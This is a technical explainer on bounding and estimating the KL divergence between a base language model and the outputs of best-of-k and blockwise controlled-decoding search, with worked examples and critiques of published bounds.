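# Measuring how far step-by-step search moves a language model's output from the base model

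## How selection changes a language model's output

Step-by-step search steers a language model's text during generation by repeatedly sampling several continuations, scoring them, and keeping one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a scorer that rates how positive a passage sounds. The model samples four continuations of the text so far, each four tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The procedure adds the highest-scoring continuation to the text and discards the other three. It repeats these steps on the longer text until it adds a continuation that contains the end of the response.

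Selection changes how often each finished response appears, so that cheerful ones become common and gloomy ones rare. The model itself stays the same, and it might have produced any of these continuations without selection. The model before any search is the base model, p, and the distribution of finished responses after search is the searched distribution, q.

Researchers treat distance from the base model as a warning sign. Mudgal and colleagues use it as a proxy for lost capabilities and for over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on what happens when a measure becomes a target, uses it to measure how much optimisation has been applied. The post reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a distance of about 10 nats (a unit defined below) before the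 true objective began to fall.

Step-by-step search can reach a high reward with few candidates. In an experiment on 1,024 prompts, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared choosing among complete responses of 256 tokens with choosing after every 16 tokens. Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among sixteen complete responses. Mudgal and colleagues likewise matched the reward of whole-response selection with up to ten times fewer candidates. For the same number of candidates, step-by-step search presumably also moves the output distribution further from the base model, but it is hard to say how much further.

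### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

A language model supplies a probability for every possible next token given the text before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(end | y₁ … y_T)

The last factor is the probability of a special symbol that marks the end of the text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that this factorization is appealing because making probabilities sum to one is far easier over the next symbol than over the infinite set of possible strings. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) notes that modern neural models output the next-symbol probabilities directly. Anyone with access to those outputs can therefore compute p(y) for any response by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols.

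The surprisal of a response y is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to y. Less probable responses have higher surprisal. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, a response's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprisal of responses drawn from it. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats.

Suppose a base model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, which gives its output an entropy of 0.325 nats. A search samples four answers and keeps the one its scorer rates highest. If the scorer rates "no" above "yes", the search returns "yes" only when all four samples are "yes", which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

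| Answer | Base probability p | Surprisal (nats) | Searched probability q | Density ratio q/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| no | 0.100 | 2.303 | 0.344 | 3.439 |

The density ratio in the last column is the factor by which search multiplies the probability of one output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of that ratio over the outputs of q:

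KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

In this example, the divergence is 0.656 × log 0.729 + 0.344 × log 3.439 = 0.217 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The largest density ratio, 3.439 in the example, measures the worst case, while the KL divergence measures the average. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that if the ratio never exceeds some number M, rejection sampling reproduces q exactly. This procedure samples from p, accepts each output with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, and tries again after a rejection. In the two-answer case, with M = 3.439, it accepts every "no" and about 21% of the "yes" answers, and takes an average of 3.4 base samples to produce each accepted one.

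The order of the two distributions matters. Reversing it in the example gives a similar value, KL(p‖q) = 0.161 nats, but with many candidates the search almost always returns "no" and the two values differ widely. KL(q‖p) rises towards a limit of 2.303 nats, the surprisal of "no" under the base model. KL(p‖q) grows without limit because it averages over the base model's outputs, nine tenths of which are "yes", an answer the search almost never returns. The order also matters for trained models. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports a divergence of 0.12 nats between GPT-3 and a version fine-tuned on human summaries when averaging over GPT-3's texts, and 0.55 nats when averaging over the fine-tuned model's.

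KL(q‖p) is the natural choice for a search because it averages over the texts users receive. It also stays finite, since selection can only pick from texts the base model can generate.

### Why the searched probability is hard to compute

Even for two ordinary language models, the KL divergence can't practically be computed by carrying out the sum, because there are infinitely many strings to sum over. The usual approach is to estimate it by sampling responses from the first distribution, q, and averaging log q(y)/p(y) over them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes and refines this method. It requires both probabilities for each sampled response, but for a search only one of them is available.

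Rearranging the definition shows exactly what is missing:

KL(q‖p) = (average surprisal, under p, of the searched outputs) − (entropy of q)

Anyone who runs the search can measure the first term, but the entropy of q requires q(y), which depends on all the candidates the model could have sampled, including the many it never did. A four-token block wins its round if its three rivals score lower, so its chance of winning depends on the score of every possible rival. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such blocks. Running the search repeatedly and counting how often each response appears doesn't give a usable estimate of q(y) either, because long responses almost never repeat.

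Mudgal and colleagues met this obstacle in their experiments. For the methods that select among sampled candidates, they plotted an upper bound on the divergence instead of measuring it. Such bounds start from the one case where q has a simple formula.

### The distribution of a single best-of-k choice

Suppose the search makes only one choice, returning the highest-scoring of k candidates sampled independently from p, and that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a sample from p scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. Then F(y) − F⁻(y) = p(y).

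The winner scores at most as high as y exactly when all k candidates do, which has probability F(y)^k. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^k. The winner is y itself in the remaining cases:

q(y) = F(y)^k − F⁻(y)^k

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula. One of its examples is a model with three outputs of probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. With four candidates, the formula gives 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. The worst output's probability falls almost to zero, while the middle one's hardly changes because it gains about as much from beating the worst output as it loses to the best. The divergence is 0.445 nats, about twice that of the two-answer model. The best output has the same probability in both models, but selection can change the distribution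 more when the scorer makes finer distinctions.

The difference of k-th powers in the formula factors into p(y) times a sum of k terms, each at most one, so q(y) is at most k × p(y). One best-of-k choice therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most k, so its KL divergence is at most log k.

A sharper bound comes from placing the outputs end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, in order of score, each occupying a length equal to its base probability. Sampling from p then amounts to picking a uniformly random point v and reading off the output underneath it, and best of k amounts to keeping the largest of k random points. The largest point has density k·v^(k−1), the case that Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use as their continuous example. Its divergence from a uniform point is

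∫₀¹ k·v^(k−1) log(k·v^(k−1)) dv = log k − (k−1)/k

The right-hand side is the single-selection bound, S(k). Reading off the output discards the point's exact position within its segment, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence. So S(k) is the most that one best-of-k choice can add to the divergence, whatever the scorer. It is always less than one nat below log k. For four candidates, S(k) is 0.636 nats and log k is 1.386. For 64 candidates, they are 3.17 and 4.16.

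### The formula as an equality

For several years researchers reported S(k) as the divergence itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the KL values for its best-of-n systems (n is the usual letter when the candidates are whole responses) as "computed analytically" from the formula. The 2023 work on language feedback gives 3.17 nats for a best-of-64 system in the same way. OpenAI's post calls the formula exact on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. Language models never meet that condition, because every response they can produce has positive probability. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) states the equality as a theorem, but notes in an appendix that the true value for a language model is smaller, though very close when each response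 is improbable.

Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality with a counterexample in which a model produces one of two outputs with equal probability and the scorer favours one of them. Best of n returns the favoured output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the divergence rises towards a limit of log 2, about 0.693 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit as n increases. In the same paper, they proved that S(n) is an upper bound in all cases. Published comparisons that used the formula had therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves a model, which made the method look worse than it was.

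For whole responses, the correction is often small. A long response usually has such a low probability that the model rarely samples it twice, so the continuous approximation is nearly right. Short factual answers are an exception. The correction is often larger for a choice among single tokens, because one token often holds most of the probability and many of the candidates are then identical.

### From one choice to a sequence

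The link between single choices and complete responses is the chain rule for KL divergence. Since p(y) and q(y) are both products of step-by-step probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. Averaging that sum over the outputs of q gives

KL(q‖p) = Σₜ E[ KL( q(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ) ) ]

where sₜ is the text before step t and the average E runs over the texts that the search itself produces. A step may be one token or a whole block. Amini and colleagues build their estimator on this decomposition: they sample the prefixes, compute the divergence of the next token exactly at each one, and add up the results. Their estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never greater than that of the plain sampling estimate.

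The prefixes come from q, so the divergence at each choice is weighted by the search's probability of reaching it. A search can change how many choices a response involves, as well as the probabilities at each choice. Suppose that in the two-answer example "no" ends the response, while "yes" leads to one further choice of the same kind. The search reaches the second choice with probability 0.656, so the total divergence is 0.217 × 1.656, or 0.360 nats. Weighting the second choice by the base model's probability of reaching it, 0.9, would incorrectly give 0.413 nats.

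When a search commits to one continuation at every step, each term in the sum is the divergence of a single best-of-k choice. The total then cannot exceed the expected number of choices multiplied by S(k), a bound that Beirami and colleagues prove for selection by blocks. Using the full log k for each choice gives a looser bound. For a response of 256 tokens with four candidates per 16-token block, there are sixteen choices and the bound is 22 nats. With a choice at every token, it is 355 nats, which corresponds to a density ratio with 155 digits. A single best-of-n choice among whole responses needs about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats, by OpenAI's calculation. Either step-by-step search moves a model's output extremely far from the base distribution, or adding log k at every step greatly overstates the distance.

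## Best of k at every step: the additive bound

The additive bound is a theorem about blockwise best-of-k, a search method Mudgal and colleagues introduced as part of controlled decoding. At each step, the base model samples k blocks of B tokens, and the search keeps the block with the highest step score. A block's step score is the scorer's rating of the partial response that ends with that block.

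The search chooses every token separately when B = 1, and chooses once among whole responses when B is larger than any response. The base model generates k tokens for each one the search keeps, whatever the block length, so the amount of computation hardly depends on B. B does affect how long a user waits, because they can read the first block once the model has written B tokens for each candidate, whereas whole-response selection shows nothing until all k responses are complete.

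Reward models usually grade finished responses, so the search needs another way to score partial ones. Mudgal and colleagues trained a scorer to predict the reward a response would eventually earn if the base model wrote the rest without search. They compared two training methods. FUDGE, which they adapted from earlier work, takes a complete response from the base model and trains the scorer to predict its reward from every prefix. Their own method, CD-Q, trains the scorer to match its own average prediction one token later, and uses the true reward only at the end of the response.

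### The proof, one block at a time

Let N be the number of blocks in a finished response, which is its length divided by B, rounded up. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(q‖p) ≤ E_q[N] × S(k)

where E_q is the average over searched responses. Their proof applies the chain rule one block at a time.

Once the search has chosen a block, the discarded candidates have no effect on later steps, and the search continues from the longer text. Whatever that text is, the next step is a single best-of-k choice of a block, so its divergence cannot exceed S(k).

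Each block adds at most S(k), but only in responses long enough to contain it. The i-th block therefore contributes at most S(k) multiplied by the probability, under q, that a response has at least i blocks. Adding these contributions gives

KL(q‖p) ≤ S(k) × [Pr_q(N ≥ 1) + Pr_q(N ≥ 2) + …] = S(k) × E_q[N]

The last step holds because a response with N blocks counts towards exactly N of the probabilities in the brackets.

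The same proof covers searches that change k from block to block, with each block contributing its own S(k). Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, use such a search because they expect the opening of a response to matter most. They illustrate it with a four-block response and a budget of twelve candidates. Using three candidates for every block gives a bound of 4 × 0.432 = 1.73 nats. A schedule of six, three, two and one gives 0.958 + 0.432 + 0.193 + 0 = 1.58 nats, since choosing from one candidate changes nothing. Front-loading the candidates therefore gives a slightly lower bound, though not necessarily a lower divergence.

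It also seems to work well. Quamar and colleagues compared front-loaded blockwise search with whole-response best-of-30 at the same computing budget, using eight language models and four datasets. The blockwise search had the higher win rate against the unsearched model in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset.

### The scorer's influence on the bound

The proof doesn't depend on what the scores measure, so the bound on the divergence holds wherever the step score comes from, as Beirami and colleagues point out. The limit is S(k) per block whether the score comes from a carefully trained scorer, a word count or a random number generator.

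Their proof assumes that a block's score is fixed before the search samples the other candidates. This assumption fails for Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), the algorithm introduced in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. RMOD balances several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and recalculates their weights at every block from the k candidates it has just sampled. A candidate's score therefore depends on the other candidates in the sample.

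The bound also holds for any rule that returns one of k independent candidates. For any set A of blocks, the rule can return a member of A only if at least one candidate belongs to A, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p(A))^k. In the continuous case, where no single block has positive probability, choosing by a fixed ranking reaches this limit for every top-ranked set, and its divergence is exactly S(k). No other rule can put more probability on a set with a given p(A), so by a standard result on majorisation (the comparison of distributions by how concentrated they are), no other rule can have a larger divergence.

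The scorer does affect the other factor, E_q[N], because it can give longer responses higher scores. Suppose the base model is equally likely to end or continue the response at every block, so its responses average two blocks. If the search draws four candidates per block and the scorer ranks continuing above ending, the search stops only when all four candidates end the response, which has probability 1/16. Searched responses then average sixteen blocks, and the bound is 16 × 0.636 = 10.2 nats.

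In this example, each choice contributes 0.459 nats to the true divergence, for a total of 7.35. Multiplying S(k) by the base model's average of two blocks would give 1.27 nats, which is below the true divergence and so not a valid bound. A scorer that prefers short responses would instead lower the bound to 0.68 nats. The average must therefore come from the searched responses. Anyone who runs the search can count the blocks in each response and multiply the average by S(k) to get the bound, without looking up any probabilities.

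### Adding log k instead of S(k)

The first overstatement comes from using log k for each choice. For k random points on the interval from 0 to 1, the density ratio at a point v is k·v^(k−1), which equals k only at v = 1. The winning point usually lies a little lower, which reduces the logarithm of the ratio by (k−1)/k on average. S(k) subtracts this amount from log k.

| Candidates k | log k (nats) | S(k) (nats) | log k divided by S(k) |
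|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.636 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.079 | 1.204 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 2.773 | 1.835 | 1.5 |

The relative error is largest when k is small, which is also when a search has enough compute to choose often. With two candidates, adding log k at each step overstates even the upper bound by a factor of 3.6.

Adding log k at each step gives a correct worst-case bound. After N choices, no response can be more than k^N times as probable as it was under the base model, so the log of the largest density ratio is at most N log k. The KL divergence is an average of the log density ratio, so it is a mistake to treat N log k as its value.

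The token-by-token figures are still large when S(k) replaces log k. For 256 single-token choices among four candidates each, the total falls from 355 nats to 163. A single choice among whole responses would need more than 10⁷⁰ candidates to reach a bound of 163 nats, so any remaining overstatement must come from something other than the use of log k.

### Published values of the bound

Papers sometimes print the additive bound in the same column as measured divergences. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* does this for RMOD, marking the values as approximate upper bounds. It tests RMOD with 16-token blocks and responses of up to 256 tokens. Dividing each RMOD value by S(k) gives the average number of blocks.

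| Candidates k | Reported bound (nats) | Bound divided by S(k) | Total with log k instead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 14.8 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 14.8 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 15.0 | 31.3 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 15.1 | 41.9 |

The quotient is about fifteen in every row, just under the sixteen blocks that the length limit allows. The reported bounds thus depend only on the number of candidates and the average response length. They would be the same for any other scorer that produced responses of the same average length.

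At k = 16, the bound is 27.73 nats for RMOD and 28.14 for the paper's simpler baseline, which gives every objective equal weight. The difference corresponds to baseline responses that are about four tokens longer, and doesn't show which method stays closer to the base model.

The paper also reports bounds for 256-token blocks. Dividing these bounds by S(k) gives about 1.6 blocks, but responses were limited to 256 tokens, so the quotient should be exactly one. Perhaps some responses ran into a second block, or the calculation used a different token count. If each response was a single block, the correct bound at k = 16 is 1.84 nats, not the reported 3.02.

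The measured values come from trained models, which supply their own probabilities. One was trained to imitate RMOD on 16,000 responses that RMOD produced with k = 16. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* estimates from samples that this model's divergence from the base model is 8.48 nats, less than a third of the bound for RMOD. This suggests that RMOD's own divergence may also be well below the bound, but the trained model may not have imitated RMOD fully. Its worst-case reward was 1.00, against 1.27 for RMOD.

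### The controlled-decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues ran the first experiments with blockwise selection in 2023, on PaLM 2-XXS, a small language model from Google. In one, they used response length as the reward, so there was no doubt that the reward measured what it should. They found that blockwise selection with six candidates matched whole-response selection with fifty in both average length and KL divergence.

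The plotted divergences of best-of-50 and the blockwise search agree, but both are upper bounds. The plot shows S(50), which is 2.93 nats, for best-of-50, and S(6), which is 0.96 nats, multiplied by the average number of blocks for the blockwise search. Since 2.93 is about three times 0.96, the two methods coincide on the plot when responses average about three blocks.

The blockwise bound may have been fairly accurate here. Later theoretical work, which Beirami and colleagues summarise, shows that whole-response best-of-n comes close to the highest reward possible for its divergence. A search that reached the same average length as best-of-50 therefore probably needed a similar divergence, close to 3 nats. If so, adding S(k) three times overstated the distance only slightly. This conclusion does not carry over to a search that makes hundreds of choices.

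The results were less favourable when the reward was a model's judgement of how helpful and harmless a reply was. Blockwise selection substantially improved the win rate with either scorer, while reweighting individual tokens by their scores (a form of soft selection) helped little. But neither blockwise method matched whole-response best-of-k at the same plotted divergence, either for these replies or for summaries.

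The scorers were probably part of the reason. On held-out pairs of replies that people had compared, the blockwise scorers agreed with the human preference about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that ranked whole responses.

Mixing bounds and measurements also affects the comparison with trained models. Mudgal and colleagues measured the divergence directly for models trained by reinforcement learning or on preference pairs, but they used an upper bound for blockwise search. The bound can only place blockwise search too far to the right on the plot. If blockwise search still outperforms a trained model there, the result holds, because its true divergence is no larger than the plotted value. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the bound may have overstated the divergence.

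They also considered only divergences below 10 nats, because they saw strong signs of over-optimisation above that. For blockwise search, this limit applies to the bound, so it may have excluded settings whose true divergence was much smaller.

In one experiment, the plotted value is not even an upper bound. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise search to a model already fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To plot the combination, they added the blockwise bound to the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original model, but KL divergences do not add up this way across different models.

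Suppose the original model gives a good answer half the time and fine-tuning raises this to 80%, a divergence of 0.193 nats. Best of two then raises it to 96%. Adding S(2), which is also 0.193 nats, gives a total of 0.386, but the true divergence from the original model is 0.525. The sum is too low because its first term averages the effect of fine-tuning over the fine-tuned model's answers. It should average over the answers the search returns, which include more of those that fine-tuning had already made common.

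### Does a shorter block give a worse trade-off?

In the experiment on helpful and harmless replies, Mudgal and colleagues also tried different block lengths, up to 32 tokens. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same plotted divergence. The obvious interpretation is that frequent selection uses divergence less efficiently, perhaps because the scorer has less text to judge at each choice, but the result could also come from how the plot measures divergence.

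A 128-token response built from 32-token blocks requires four choices, and with eight candidates per choice the bound is 4.8 nats. With 8-token blocks there are sixteen choices, and the bound is 3.1 nats for two candidates and 6.9 nats for three. Comparing the two block lengths at equal plotted divergence therefore means comparing eight candidates per long block with two or three per short block. If the bound overstates the divergence more for short blocks, this comparison uses too few candidates for them.

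Comparing rewards at a fixed number of candidates avoids this problem, because it requires no estimate of divergence. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* makes two such comparisons with k = 16. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, RMOD's worst-case win rate rose as the blocks shrank from 256 tokens to 16. On a second dataset, with blocks of 4 to 128 tokens, reward improved most at 16 and 32. The paper tentatively attributes the smaller improvement from very short blocks to the difficulty of predicting how small differences between them will affect the final reward. Between 16 tokens and a whole response, more frequent selection increases reward, but these comparisons don't show how much it increases divergence.

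The paper infers from the bound that longer blocks keep RMOD closer to the base model. This may be true, but it does not follow from the bound alone, because a search with shorter blocks could have a higher upper bound on its divergence and still diverge less.

The paper's rewards can be used to calculate how loose the bound would have to be for the shorter blocks to have no disadvantage. With two candidates per 16-token block, RMOD reached a worst-case reward of 0.678 at a bound of 2.87 nats. With 256-token blocks, it reached 0.615 with four candidates and 0.740 with eight. If each of these longer-block runs is treated as a single choice, their bounds are 0.64 and 1.20 nats, and interpolating between them puts a reward of 0.678 at about 0.92 nats. Judged by the bounds, the shorter blocks therefore need about three times as much divergence for the same reward. If the true divergence of the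 16-token search were only a third of its bound, the two would be equally efficient. The bound could conceivably overstate the divergence by that much, because short blocks sampled from the same text are often identical, which gives the scorer few distinct candidates to choose from.

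## Predictable tokens and the true size of the sum

When a language model is nearly certain of its next token, four samples are usually all the same token, so the scorer's choice among them barely changes the output distribution. The additive bound still includes S(k) for that step, as if all the candidates were different.

Suppose the base model gives one token probability 0.99 and another 0.01, and the search draws four candidates. All four are the common token with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. If the scorer prefers the rare token, the search returns it whenever it appears among the candidates, so its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.039. The divergence is

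0.9606 × log(0.9606/0.99) + 0.0394 × log(0.0394/0.01) = 0.025 nats

If the scorer ranks the common token higher, the search returns that token unless all four candidates are the rare one, which happens once in 100 million steps. The divergence is then log(1/0.99), or 0.010 nats. S(4) is 0.636 nats, which is 63 times this divergence and 25 times the divergence when the scorer ranks the rare token higher.

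Selection makes the rare token almost four times as probable, close to the maximum for four candidates. But the KL divergence is an average over outputs, and this increase applies to only 4% of them. When the tokens the scorer prefers have a small total probability r, the divergence is roughly k × r × S(k), because the search finds one of them in a fraction of about k × r of its attempts.

The approximation fails once k × r is no longer small. With 100 candidates, the search returns the rare token 63% of the time, and the divergence is 2.27 nats, compared with 3.62 for S(100). But if the scorer prefers the common token, the divergence never exceeds 0.010 nats, no matter how many candidates the search draws.

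Most responses mix predictable steps with open ones. A 200-token response might have 160 steps like the example, with the rare token preferred, and 40 steps so open that the four candidates are practically never the same. The predictable steps would add 4.0 nats in total and the open steps 25.5, for a sum of about 29 nats. The additive bound is 127 nats, more than four times that sum, and adding log 4 at every step gives 277 nats, more than nine times the sum.

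This calculation requires the scorer's ranking of every token, including those the search never sampled. If the scorer rates the whole vocabulary at once, the best-of-k formula gives the exact divergence of each step. Amini and colleagues show that, for two ordinary language models, summing over the vocabulary at each token doesn't change the order of the running time, since the models compute all those probabilities anyway. A scorer that has to read each candidate separately would need tens of thousands of evaluations per token. In that case, the alternative is a bound that uses only the base probabilities of the tokens the search returned.

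### The surprisal ceiling

The simplest such bound comes from the rearranged definition of the KL divergence, the average surprisal of the searched outputs minus the entropy of q. That entropy is never negative, so

KL(q‖p) ≤ E_q[−log p(y)]

This surprisal ceiling holds for any search procedure, because the argument doesn't depend on candidates or scores. The ceiling is exact when the search always returns the same response to a prompt, as a deterministic search does.

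In the two-token example, the ceiling is 0.191 nats if the scorer ranks the rare token higher. That is well above the true value of 0.025 nats but less than a third of S(4). If the scorer ranks the common token higher, the ceiling is 0.010 nats, which is almost exact.

As the number of candidates k grows, S(k) increases without limit, but the ceiling rises only if the search starts returning less probable text. For large enough k, the ceiling is therefore the smaller of the two, unless the surprisal of the possible responses has no upper limit.

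The ceiling is loose at open steps. If each of the 40 open steps in the 200-token response offers 1,000 equally likely tokens, each token has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. The ceiling for the whole response is then 307 nats, higher than the total from adding log 4 at every step. Choosing among k = 4 candidates can't produce that much divergence, but the ceiling doesn't depend on k.

### Allowing for repeated candidates

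Beirami and colleagues prove a bound for a single choice that uses both the number of candidates and the probability of the winner. Let ε be the base probability of the token the search returns. The search can return that token only if at least one of the k candidates is a copy of it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The density ratio is therefore at most that probability divided by ε. Taking logarithms, averaging over the searched outputs and applying the chain rule gives a bound for a whole response:

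KL(q‖p) ≤ E_q Σₜ log[(1 − (1 − εₜ)^k)/εₜ]

Here εₜ is the base probability of the token chosen at step t, or of the block when the search selects blocks. Each term is at most log k and at most the surprisal of the chosen token, so the repeated-candidate bound is never worse than the surprisal ceiling or the sum of log k over the steps.

For the two-token example with the rare token preferred, the bound is

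0.9606 × 0.010 + 0.0394 × 1.371 = 0.064 nats

The true value is 0.025. The bound differs because it treats every returned token as the one the scorer rates highest. When the search returns the common token, the bound adds 0.010 nats, but the true log ratio is −0.030 because the search makes that token slightly rarer.

Over the 200-token response, the repeated-candidate bound is about 66 nats, roughly half the additive bound and a little over twice the true divergence. Most of the remaining excess over the true divergence comes from the open steps, where each term is close to log 4 instead of S(4).

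Combining the two bounds removes that excess. The text so far determines how predictable the next token is, so before each step one can choose S(k) if no token dominates and the repeated-candidate term if one does. Both are valid bounds on the step's divergence given that text, and the total for the example falls to 36 nats. The choice must not depend on which token the search then selects, because S(k) bounds only the average over all possible outcomes of a step.

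Some searches delete duplicate continuations. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that removes them before a reward model scores the candidates, to avoid repeating evaluations. In a best-of-k choice, removing duplicates does not affect the divergence, because the highest-scoring candidate stays the same.

Suppose the search instead replaced copies with fresh samples until it had two distinct tokens. In the two-token example, it would always have both to choose from. If the scorer ranked the rare token higher, the search would always choose it, giving a divergence of 4.6 nats. S(2), which is 0.193 nats, would not apply, because the search would need about 100 draws on average to find both tokens, rather than two.

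### A sharper estimate that nobody has proved

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator meant to be accurate for both predictable and open choices. For n candidates and a winner with base probability ε, it is

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

The formula describes a model in which one output has probability ε and the highest score, while the rest of the probability is spread over infinitely many outputs. The first part is the contribution of the lower-scoring outputs, calculated with the same integral that gives S(n), and the second part is the contribution of the top output.

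The table compares the three quantities for a token chosen from four candidates.

| Base probability of the chosen token | Surprisal (nats) | Repeated-candidate term (nats) | d₄ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.629 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.235 | 0.635 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.371 | 0.636 |

For improbable tokens, d₄ levels off at S(4), whereas the repeated-candidate term rises to log 4. Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n always lies between zero and S(n), so the estimate never exceeds the single-selection bound.

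Whether it is always high enough is an open question. The divergence is provably at most d_n(ε) when ε is the probability of the output with the highest possible score. But a search may never find that output, and if the output is rare, the bound is no better than S(n). In the two-token example with the rare token preferred, this bound is 0.636 nats.

Their practical estimator therefore uses the probability of whichever output the search returned, averaged over many runs. In the example, this gives 0.035 nats, much closer to the true 0.025. They conjecture that the average is always an upper bound. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. If the conjecture holds for every single choice, the chain rule extends it to sequences. For the 200-token response, the sum is 31 nats, and the true value is 29.

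The estimator tracked the exact divergence closely in artificial examples. With equally likely outcomes, the divergence levels off once the number of candidates reaches about the number of outcomes. Another example used a five-outcome model whose best outcome had a probability of one in 10,000. Its divergence flattened early and rose again only at around 10,000 candidates, when the search began to find the best outcome. In cases like this, the estimate varies a lot between runs because it depends on whether a rare outcome turned up.

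They then tested Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on four prompts from the Alpaca collection of instructions. Two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", had predictable answers. For these, S(n) was already loose at about 20 candidates, while the estimator was very close to the proven bound, which they calculated by approximating the best response's probability from 100 samples. If a model gives one answer probability 0.9 and the scorer ranks that answer highest, the divergence approaches 0.105 nats as the number of candidates grows, whereas S(20) is 2.05 nats.

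The four prompts were chosen by hand. The first experiment scored responses by the model's own log-likelihood, which favours the most probable response, the case in which S(n) overstates the divergence most. The results were similar when the score rewarded short responses instead. All these tests involved a single choice among complete responses. Choosing one token is more like answering the capital-of-France prompt than writing an essay, so the estimator should suit token-by-token search, but errors too small to notice in one choice could add up over hundreds of choices.

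### How predictable real text is

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at over a million positions in text that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 nats at only 20%. A 60/40 choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.672 nats. The two-token example, at 0.056 nats, is thus less predictable than half the tokens in this text.

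Low-entropy tokens mostly complete something already started, such as a word, a fragment of code or a mathematical expression. High-entropy tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forks, tend to be words like "however", "since" and "suppose" that determine where the reasoning goes next.

These measurements limit the divergence. A best-of-k choice can't make any token more than k times as probable, so the average surprisal of the chosen token is at most k times the entropy of the step. The divergence of the step has the same limit. With four candidates, half of the steps in the Qwen3-8B text can add at most 0.04 nats each. Even if each of the remaining steps added the full S(4), the average would be 0.334 nats per step, or 86 nats for a 256-token response, compared with the additive bound of 163 nats.

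*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. If those steps count as zero and all the others as S(4), the sum for 256 tokens is about 65 nats.

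Both figures are probably still too high, because at many of the remaining steps the model has only a few likely tokens. With four candidates, a step split 60/40 between two tokens adds 0.48 nats if the less likely token scores higher and 0.40 if the more likely one does.

Average entropy gives a second way to estimate the surprisal ceiling. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports it as a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of two means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The logarithm of the branching factor is the average entropy per token, and multiplying it by 256 estimates the ceiling for a 256-token response, provided the search returns text as predictable as the model's ordinary output.

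| Model and task | Branching factor | Entropy per token (nats) | Estimated ceiling for 256 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, science and maths questions | 1.23 | 0.207 | 53 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, same questions | 1.28 | 0.247 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without alignment training, same questions | 1.35 | 0.300 | 77 |
| Open-source model after preference training, stories | 2.17 | 0.775 | 198 |
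| Same model before alignment training, stories | 4.05 | 1.399 | 358 |

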